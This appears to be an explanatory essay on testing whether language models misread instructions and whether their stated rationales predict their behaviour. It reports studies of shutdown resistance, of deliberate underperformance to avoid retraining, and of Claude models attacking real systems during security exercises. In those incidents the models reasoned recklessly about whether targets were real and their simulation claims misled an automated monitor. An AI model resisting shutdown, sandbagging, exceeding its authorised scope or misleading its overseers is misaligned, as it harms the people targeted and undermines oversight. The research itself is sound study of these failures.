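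The traces suggest that the model was unsure whether the math or the shutdown mattered more, or that it saw the shutdown as an obstacle it was meant to get around. Giving the shutdown priority over everything else rules out both readings, so the 100% result doesn't show which was responsible. The rewritten prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Correcting that mistake may account for some of the improvement from 84% to 100%.

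The same wording also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 episodes of each version tested. This is a useful check because the researchers had developed the wording on Gemini. They didn't report a placebo edit, but extra length alone is unlikely to have eliminated every failure. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. With 500 episodes, the limit is 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that more episodes or a modified environment might bring the resistance back.

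### Orders that override a motive

In the online discussion of the study, one reader objected that an explicit order can override a motive without removing it. A model might infer that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, but give more weight to a clear instruction to allow shutdown. Perfect compliance would then show only that the order outweighed the motive. The reader expected that adding a separate instruction to fix each such behavior would stop working as models took on longer tasks.

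Google DeepMind's researchers replied that they had used the new wording to find out what affected the model's behavior in this environment, and weren't offering it as a general solution. They said that the user's goals, combined with unclear priorities, were enough to explain the results. Their experiment didn't rule out a preference for survival, but they no longer considered the original behavior evidence of one.

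The table shows what three explanations predict.

| Version | Unsure which instruction has priority | Knowingly puts the task first | Wants to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown has priority | Complies | Complies if the order is strong enough | Complies if the order is strong enough |
| Shutdown has priority, and a newer model will replace it | Complies | Complies if the order is strong enough | Resists more than in the version above |
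| Shutdown comes after the task | Complies | Complies | Resists |

The last version answers the objection best because it contains no instruction about priorities that could override a motive to keep running. A model with that motive would still have had a reason to resist, but all three models complied every time. The evidence is weaker if the models didn't think the threat was real, as Gemini's remarks about a test suggest.

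None of these versions distinguishes a confused model from one that knowingly puts the task first. Gemini's statement that it needed to complete its main task fits both. An investigator could describe the situation to the model in a new conversation and ask what the user would want it to do. If the model answers that it should allow the shutdown, but resists when it is doing the task, it is more likely to be disregarding what the user wants than misunderstanding it. This wouldn't be certain, because the model may act on a different reading from the one it states.

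Clearer wording doesn't always work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of Palisade's experiment with 13 models. The strength and clarity of the instructions affected how often the models resisted, but some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

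Google DeepMind had already tried the clarified prompts from an earlier Palisade follow-up and found them less effective than its own. Its researchers took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. That may be right, but an investigator could use the same argument to defend a diagnosis of misunderstanding against any result, blaming the original wording if the error disappears and the new wording if it persists. To avoid this, the investigator should choose the new wording in advance and check separately that the model can restate it correctly. If the model understands the new instruction but still makes the error, that should count against the diagnosis.

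### Edits that change more than the reading

In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe a case in which the trace showed which sentence to suspect. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test that it could easily pass. A document said that a model scoring above 50% would be trained to remove its abilities instead of being deployed. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its traces, it often quoted the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed" and concluded that the user wanted it to do badly, although the scores alone might look like an attempt to protect itself.

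Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence, made the document longer and marked the passage about consequences as for developers only. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5%. In another version, they moved the passage to a change log at the bottom, with a note that they had taken it out of the main text so that models wouldn't see it. The rate fell to 4.2%, close to R1's rate when it had a reason to do well. o3's rate fell from 31.6% to zero with clearer versions. Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion about the user's intent fully explained both models' behavior.

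But these edits also made the consequences less prominent, and one version told models to ignore them. A model that was protecting itself might have changed its behavior for that reason. A better test of the misreading would change only the sentence that R1 kept quoting. When a reader of *Why Did My Model Do That?* disputed the conclusion about o3, the researchers replied that they were less confident about that model because they hadn't seen its full trace, and that they regretted stating the conclusion so strongly.

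Aditya and Gerson call this the main difficulty with their method, since it's often hard to know what an edit changed. Another difficulty is that one cause can hide another. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email to investors. The model found a legal review showing that the company's biggest client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it revealed this to the investors. When the researchers replaced the review with mundane content, the model never raised such concerns. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and removing several possible reasons for the disclosure together lowered it to about 3%.

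Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers had removed several other reasons. That difference is small, but the same thing could happen with a misread task. If two phrases in an instruction both suggest that absences count as zero, rewriting only one may not help because the other still misleads the model. An investigator who tested only single edits would then wrongly conclude that neither phrase contributed to the misreading.

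The researchers got a list of causes to test from Kimi's stated reasons, but not a correct ranking of them. Kimi cited many motives at once, and the ethical concerns that had the largest effect were not the ones it cited most often.

### Repairing annotation codebooks

Researchers who label large numbers of texts write a codebook, a set of categories with rules for applying them. When a model does the labeling, the codebook serves as its instructions. Codebooks suit the rewriting test well because each rule applies to hundreds of texts that people have already labeled.

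Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, audited two published codebooks using Llama-3.3-70B. They first found the categories that the model handled worst on a development sample. They then read five to ten texts for each common error and assigned the error to one of four sources:

- **The model:** the written rule clearly supports the human label.
- **The human labels:** the rule supports the model's answer, or people labeled similar texts differently.
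- **The codebook:** the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it.
- **The concept:** settling the case would take a new rule that the codebook's definitions don't imply.

They revised a rule only if the same flaw appeared in most of the texts they had read. They based the diagnosis mainly on the rules, the texts and the labels, and treated the model's rationales as supplementary. Then they tested the revisions on texts they hadn't used for the diagnosis, keeping the model and all its settings unchanged.

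One codebook sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. The model recognized only 42% of the reports that belonged in "Other" and labeled 30% of them as assassinations. Tai and Li traced this to two rules. The first defined "Other" mostly by what it wasn't. The second classified a case as an assassination when a body showed marks of violence, even if nothing suggested the killer had singled out the victim. The revised codebook specified when "Other" applies and required evidence that the victim was targeted before a case could be labeled an assassination.

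On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for "Other" rose from .43 to .54, with a 95% range of .03 to .19 for the gain. "Riot" rose from .73 to .77 although its rule hadn't changed, probably because the model put fewer riots in "Other". "Assassination" also improved, but chance could explain the gain. Tai and Li didn't use a placebo edit, but if the longer text had simply made the model more careful, most categories should have improved, and the average across all 12 hardly changed.

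They did not reword the rule for another weak category, government attacks on civilians. The model found only 46% of these attacks, but the human labels were inconsistent. For nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the homes of suspected militants, people had sometimes chosen this category and sometimes attacks on combatants. Rewording the rule to raise the score would have meant fitting it to those inconsistencies.

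The other codebook classifies politicians' statements about European summits by whether they claim credit, share credit, shift blame or only describe. Of 70 statements the model labeled "Descriptive", 29 belonged elsewhere. One rule treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allowed credit for future actions. The revised rule made such statements descriptive only if they credited nobody in particular. On 321 new statements, the F1 score for sharing credit rose from .59 to .65, and the scores for claiming credit and shifting blame rose by smaller amounts. The score for "Descriptive" fell from .62 to .61 because the narrower rule made the model miss more of the statements that did belong there.

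People had trouble with this codebook too. The original coders, who had trained together, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .78 (a measure of agreement similar to kappa). Independent coders who had only the published text reached about .43. The trained coders evidently shared some understandings they never wrote down.

The revisions only partly carried over to another model. On the violence codebook, Google's Gemma-4-31B had the same trouble with "Other" and assassination, and the revision written for Llama raised Gemma's scores by .05 for "Other" and by up to .08 for "Riot". On the summit codebook, the Llama revision didn't produce the same gains for Gemma, so Tai and Li wrote another based on Gemma's errors. It raised Gemma's score for sharing credit by .04 but lowered Llama's scores by .03 for sharing credit and .05 for claiming credit. A revision that helps both models is good evidence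 that the original wording was unclear, while one that helps one model and harms the other may only compensate for how one model tends to interpret the wording.

The revision succeeded, but an F1 score of .54 is still low, so the wording was only one cause of the errors. As Tai and Li acknowledge, a higher score doesn't prove that the new rule captures the concept better, only that it helps the model reproduce the existing labels.

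Disagreement between models can help locate unclear rules before anyone has a set of correct labels. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using an early codebook. For each remark, they measured disagreement as

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*,

where *p* is the share of models choosing a label, *n* is the number of models, and the sum covers every label that at least one model chose. *D* is 0 if all the models agree, 1 if they all differ, and about .39 if six models split evenly between two labels. The teacher could do the same with lists of scores, and a split between 75 and 56.25 would point to the handling of absences. The method would miss a misreading that all the models shared.

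Experts then labeled some of the disputed remarks and explained their choices, and a model used these explanations to revise the codebook. With the revised version, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that the project's experts had refined over six months. Two automatic methods that revised the codebook without any correct labels produced worse results than the early version. Models can evidently reveal where a rule is unclear without being able to tell which reading its author intended.

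### A targeted correction and a generic retry

If only the failures are rerun, some will usually disappear by chance, even with the same prompt. A generic retry, which asks the model to try again carefully, gives a baseline for this. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) compared a generic retry with a correction based on the model's traces.

In one experiment, Llama3-70B, an older open model, had to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula would satisfy every condition. A single choice that works proves the answer is yes, but proving the answer is no requires ruling out every choice, for example by dividing the problem into cases and showing that each leads to a contradiction. The model usually got these formulas wrong by claiming that a solution existed. The reasoning traces for its wrong answers contained more checking of individual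 candidates and less searching for contradictions than the traces for its correct answers.

Sourav and Balwani therefore wrote a prompt that told the model to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences, look for contradictions, and claim a solution only after checking it in full. They tried both prompts on 52 of the false claims.

| Prompt | False claims corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
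| Original | | 13.3% |
| Generic retry | 6 of 52 | 10.0% |
| Targeted correction | 44 of 52 | 85.0% |

The targeted prompt's correction rate was 73 percentage points higher than the retry's (95% range about 62 to 85), so the errors were not just due to chance on the first attempt. The traces also changed as expected from the diagnosis, with more searching for contradictions and fewer early commitments to a solution. However, a model told to look for contradictions may write about them whether or not this helps.

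Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that the retry wasn't a proper placebo, because it was shorter and less detailed than the correction. Another prompt they tested partly makes up for this. It told the model to keep track of the conditions, check its assumptions and show its work. False claims of a solution became more common, so detailed advice to be careful evidently doesn't help by itself.

A more serious problem is that none of the formulas in this comparison had a solution. The targeted prompt discourages the model from claiming to have found a solution, so accuracy would have risen even if the prompt had only made the model answer "no solution" more often. Testing the same prompt on formulas that do have solutions would show whether the model still finds them. The teacher has a similar problem if every test list contains an absence. "An absence is not a score of zero" might lead a model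 to drop real zeros too, and the teacher would need lists with real zeros to find out.

The model may also have understood the question but chosen a poor way to answer it, as the Malaysian girl did with the pizza. A prompt that supplies a method can correct that error too, so its success doesn't show that the model had misread the question.

### Mistake or recklessness in the Anthropic incidents

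Diagnosis is hardest when a model states a false belief that would excuse what it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In their traces, the models often described the real systems as simulated. Anthropic largely accepted these statements and wrote that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

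In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and withdrew that account. The company acknowledged that it had been too confident about what the models believed, because it had relied only on their own statements. It now attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is doing, and to recklessness, in which it pursues a task even though this could cause harm.

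The researchers tested the models' stated beliefs by editing the evidence in the original records and rerunning the models from points in those records. If a model attacks a target only because it thinks the target is simulated, it should stop when shown evidence that the target is real, whereas a reckless model would admit that the target might be real and continue the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software. At the point where it was about to commit to that plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, regardless of the evidence. Its stated belief changed a great deal and its behavior did not, so the belief can't have been the main reason it acted.

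When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Because that line stated a fact rather than giving an order, the objection that orders can override motives has less force here. The model apparently wouldn't attack a target it knew was real but would accept a substantial chance that the target was real, which is reckless even if it sincerely believed it was in a simulation.

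It is harder to tell whether the model sincerely believed that the network was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident without the rest of the record, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment after only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the model's prompt told it that everything was simulated and the copies had no such prompt. But the model became less willing to admit that it might be affecting real systems as evidence of a real network accumulated. When the researchers interrupted the record to ask, the share of answers that admitted this peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan and fell to around 15% within 200 actions. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when asked in a private note that its operators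 wouldn't read (27% compared with 13%). New evidence that the network was simulated doesn't explain either difference.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The researchers separately edited the evidence about whether the company was real and whether it was part of the exercise.

| Edit to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 continued to access the company's system |
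|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The first edit serves roughly as a control, because it adds realistic detail without challenging the belief that mattered. The notice challenges that belief, and most of the attacks stopped. This is much stronger evidence of a real mistake about permission than the evidence that Mythos 5 was mistaken about the simulation. But a mistaken model can also be reckless if it doesn't check the belief its behavior depends on, and Opus 4.7 rarely did. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, yet when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

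In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from an internal research model that stopped when it recognized a real company. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. They then added a sentence to its reasoning. The model always stopped when the sentence said the situation was real, never when it said the situation was simulated, and in 14% of runs when the sentence was neutral, so interrupting the reasoning made little difference by itself. The model's behavior depended heavily on how its reasoning described the situation. The original run also made the model look more cautious than it usually was.

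These tests have limits. The edited records still contained everything the model had already done, which may have encouraged it to continue, and Anthropic relied on other models to classify most of the results. Its tools for reading the network's internal activity found only weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted what it wrote. Investigators can use a stated belief to choose which fact to change, and the statement may describe the model's view accurately. But the statement can't show that the model looked at the evidence fairly or would have behaved better if it had known the truth.

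Such statements can also mislead automated oversight. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it treated the talk of a simulation as evidence that the actions were harmless.

The task's wording was also part of the problem, because none of the original prompts specified which systems the models could attack. When the researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A clarification that works in a short test may therefore fail in a long task, so an investigator should test it at the point where the error occurs.

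## Measuring whether rationales predict behavior on changed inputs

Rewriting the task can confirm that a model misread one instruction. But to judge how far to trust the model's next rationale, which may concern a task that nobody has time to test, an investigator needs to know how well the model's rationales have predicted its behavior over many tasks. Researchers call this simulatability, which means how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs.

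### Two predictions and a score

The usual measurement has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The investigator changes the question, for example by altering one of the facts in it.
3. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. The observer then makes a second prediction after reading the explanation.
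4. The model answers the changed question, and the investigator scores both predictions.

The difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain. An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

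If observers' accuracy rises from .70 to .79, the normalized gain is .09/.30 = .30. The same nine-point rise from .85 would give .09/.15 = .60. A score of 1 means observers got every prediction right with the explanation, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means they did worse with it.

The score is a net figure. In 100 predictions with 30 initial errors, a gain of .30 could mean that the explanations corrected nine errors and caused none, or that they corrected 15 and caused six. A low score doesn't prove that the explanations were false. If an observer can already tell how the model treats absences, a rationale that describes this accurately won't improve the observer's predictions.

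### Profiles and moral dilemmas

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions. In six of their seven datasets, the model read a short profile and made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The changed profile came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models served as observers.

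Explanations helped observers predict the behavior of all 18 models. Average accuracy was 64% to 75% without explanations, depending on the model, and explanations raised it by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model. It was 35% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

One pair shows how an explanation can help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the changed profile, she had more years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when given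 its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

But when Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with ones from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the normalized gains were usually nearly as large.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
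| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation improved predictions of its behavior more than the other model's did in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the other model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain wouldn't pass Nisbett and Wilson's observer test.

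Some of the shared benefit may come from making observers more cautious about predicting a change. When a model kept its original answer, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have this effect, even if it doesn't describe the model's reasons.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. The share of explanations that were highly misleading ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. These figures include errors the explanations didn't cause, because some observers would have been wrong anyway and some models' answers varied by chance.

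In one of these cases, a self-driving car with failed brakes could hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing against the signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and then swerved after the swap. Each model answered each version only once, so it would take repeated runs to rule out chance. But if the pattern is stable, the stated principle can't have decided the original answer.

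The moral dilemmas had the lowest average normalized gain, 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. For one Gemma 3 model, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, meaning observers predicted its behavior less accurately with its explanations than without them.

### Strange behavior in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a less favorable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which started from behavior that looked odd. They built CHIVE, a system that runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 experiments to find the cause. A final check scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

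In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically after tracing each step of the calculation correctly. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other edits supported the conclusion that the original names had caused the error.

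| Names of the two parameters | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| max, min, with a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, b | 3% |

The comment stated the correct interpretation but barely helped, and with 30 responses per version, the small improvement could be chance. An investigator who tested the diagnosis only by adding this clarification might have rejected it, even though it was correct. Removing the misleading names was a more sensitive test.

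Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Even the false claims were plausible, because the investigating model had selected those edits to test.

The researchers then asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own odd behavior. Five observers, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims no better with these explanations than with the conversation alone. Training the two models on CHIVE's findings made their explanations useful to the weakest observers but harmful to the strongest. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

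Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a particular edit would change their behavior. Both models then did about as well as Opus 4.8, which judged the same claims from the same conversations. But Llama-3.1-8B, when trained on the data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, so there was no sign that Qwen had special knowledge of itself.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how removing part of a prompt would change its answer, while limiting how much its other behavior shifted. The training examples described the original model's behavior, but where the trained model had come to behave differently, its explanations matched its new behavior 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. This is promising for future models, but it doesn't make the explanations of models without such training more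 reliable.

A reasoning trace can also miss the cause. CHIVE found that Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb* when asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In its trace, the model wrote that the show had been a big hit. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like the shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings, the model gave a plausible reason for a choice that depended heavily on position.

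### People as observers

A person, such as a teacher or developer, may be the one diagnosing a misunderstood task, rather than another model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer changed versions of yes-or-no general knowledge questions. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% over 700 predictions, a normalized gain of about 5%. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the 95% range for the difference would be about −3 to 7 points. Yet the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

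The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when GPT-4 stated a criterion that also settled the new question. For example, one volunteer predicted GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch from its earlier mention of a program that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. Other explanations drew attention to a detail that didn't determine the new answer. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, a volunteer expected GPT-4 to call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

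The explanations helped models far more than people. They raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model observer agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A high score with model observers therefore doesn't show that people will benefit.

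The type of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. To compare with the models' own rationales, the researchers also altered the passage to find which parts most affected the answer, and gave GPT-5 mini the top-ranked sentence or word.

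| What the observer received | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

The traces probably helped in part by pointing out facts in the passage. In one trace, the model noted that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. Such facts can help predict any model that reads the same passage. Llama 3's traces improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

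In the study with volunteers, however, traces and post-hoc explanations helped observer models about equally. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than their traces. The traces averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, so observers may have had trouble finding the important factors in them. A trace may be more useful when the new question depends on facts in the trace, while a short explanation may be more useful when the observer only needs to know what the model considered important.

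### Factors that models mention but barely use

To predict a model's decision, an observer has to know how much each factor matters, and a rationale that mentions a factor may not show this. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked models to decide whether to check safety evidence before launching a system, such as an assistant for emergency triage. Each prompt stated the cost of checking, the probability of finding a problem and how serious problems tended to be. Tafveez selected cases in which the model had decided not to check, then changed one factor at a time.

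When Tafveez raised the stated probability to 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its new rationales, depending on how strictly one counts a mention, but changed its decision in only 30% of the 37 cases. Removing the cost of checking, by contrast, reversed at least 91% of decisions for each of the four models tested.

Changes in presentation had the opposite pattern. In some prompts, the evidence was a vague set of background records. Replacing these with a named report reversed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the rationales mentioned the change. Tafveez selected these cases because they seemed sensitive to presentation, so the effect would be smaller in general.

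Sonnet's statements about probability may have been true. A model can consider a 70% chance of a problem and still decide that checking isn't worth it. Probability also had some effect overall, since Sonnet checked the evidence in 60% of runs when the stated probability was 10% and in 81% when it was 70%. But an observer who assumed that a factor mentioned in nearly every rationale must be decisive would have mispredicted many of its decisions. Similarly, if a model mentions an absence every time it averages a student's grades, that doesn't show whether the absence affects its calculation.

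### Why the studies disagree

The tasks differ in what an explanation has to reveal. In most of Mayne and colleagues' datasets, the possible causes are a few features listed in the profile, and most are legitimate reasons for a prediction. CHIVE looks for surprising behavior, whose cause may be a parameter name or a position in a list. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference may explain the contrast between the two studies. An investigator who starts from a puzzling wrong answer has a task closer to CHIVE's.

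The baselines also differ, because Mayne and colleagues' observers first saw only the model's yes or no, whereas CHIVE's observers saw its whole response. In the randomNum case, that response already contained the traced calculation. Asking for an explanation might therefore add little when the model has written "225 ÷ 4 = 56.25", but more when it has written only "56.25".

Stronger observers generally gain less from rationales. Among Mayne and colleagues' observers, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. Dividing by the room for improvement gives normalized gains of 34% and 23%, so normalizing doesn't fully remove the difference. But a low starting point doesn't guarantee a large gain, since Hong and Roth's volunteers started at 61% and barely improved.

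The score depends on which changed inputs researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain fell as the changed profiles became less similar to the originals. In the study with volunteers, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the new question included extra facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the new question. Without explanations, the volunteers were right 82% of the time when the new question changed a word such as "some" or "all", but only 36% of the time, worse than guessing, when it reversed an assumption.

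No study varied these four conditions together, so how much each contributed is unknown. A useful next experiment would give the same observers the same explanations twice, once with only the answer and once with the full response.

### A test designed for readings

Results about decision criteria apply only partly to interpretations of a task. A criterion such as time at a company is one consideration among several, and observers have to guess its weight, but an interpretation such as "an absence counts as zero" often determines the answer exactly. A rationale that states the interpretation the model acted on should therefore be more useful for predicting its behavior than one that lists criteria.

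But how well models explain their criteria on clearly worded tasks doesn't show how often they state a misreading. CHIVE includes some misreadings. In one, Gemma-3-27B had to write the opening of a script titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". It wrote about the actor's secret charity work, but stopped doing so when CHIVE replaced "Crew" with "Fans", apparently because the model had taken the original title to be about a literal gift. Misreadings are only part of CHIVE's collection, though, so its overall result may not hold for them.

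A small test could start with 40 instructions that allow at least two sensible readings, including some the model is known to misread. For each instruction, the investigator writes five new inputs on which the readings give different answers. The model answers each input ten times, each time in a new conversation and without being asked for reasons. Observers then predict its most common answer. Repetition matters because a single response may differ from the most common one. In Mayne and colleagues' study, which scored each prediction against a single response, even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have had a normalized gain of only 78%.

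Three groups of observers would see the original task, the model's original answer and the new inputs. The first group would get no rationale, the second would get one from another model that gave the same answer, and the third would get the model's own. With separate groups, no observer could remember a rationale from another condition. If the teacher will read the rationales, the observers should be people like the teacher. The results might look like these invented ones.

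| What observers saw | Correct predictions | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | |
| Answer and another model's rationale | 72% | .30 |
| Answer and the model's own rationale | 84% | .60 |

Here, an outsider's rationale provides half the gain, and the rest requires the model's own. The model will probably read all five inputs for an instruction the same way, so they aren't independent, and the investigator should treat the sample as 40 instructions rather than 200 predictions. If the 24-point gain from the model's own rationale has a standard deviation of 40 points across instructions, its 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 36 points.

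The investigator should report results separately for tasks the model originally got wrong, since those are the ones people will want to diagnose. It would also help to count the rationales that give no interpretation of the task and those that give one the model's later answers contradict. Many omissions would be a reason to ask the model more questions, and frequent contradictions would be a reason to test every stated interpretation before rewriting an instruction.
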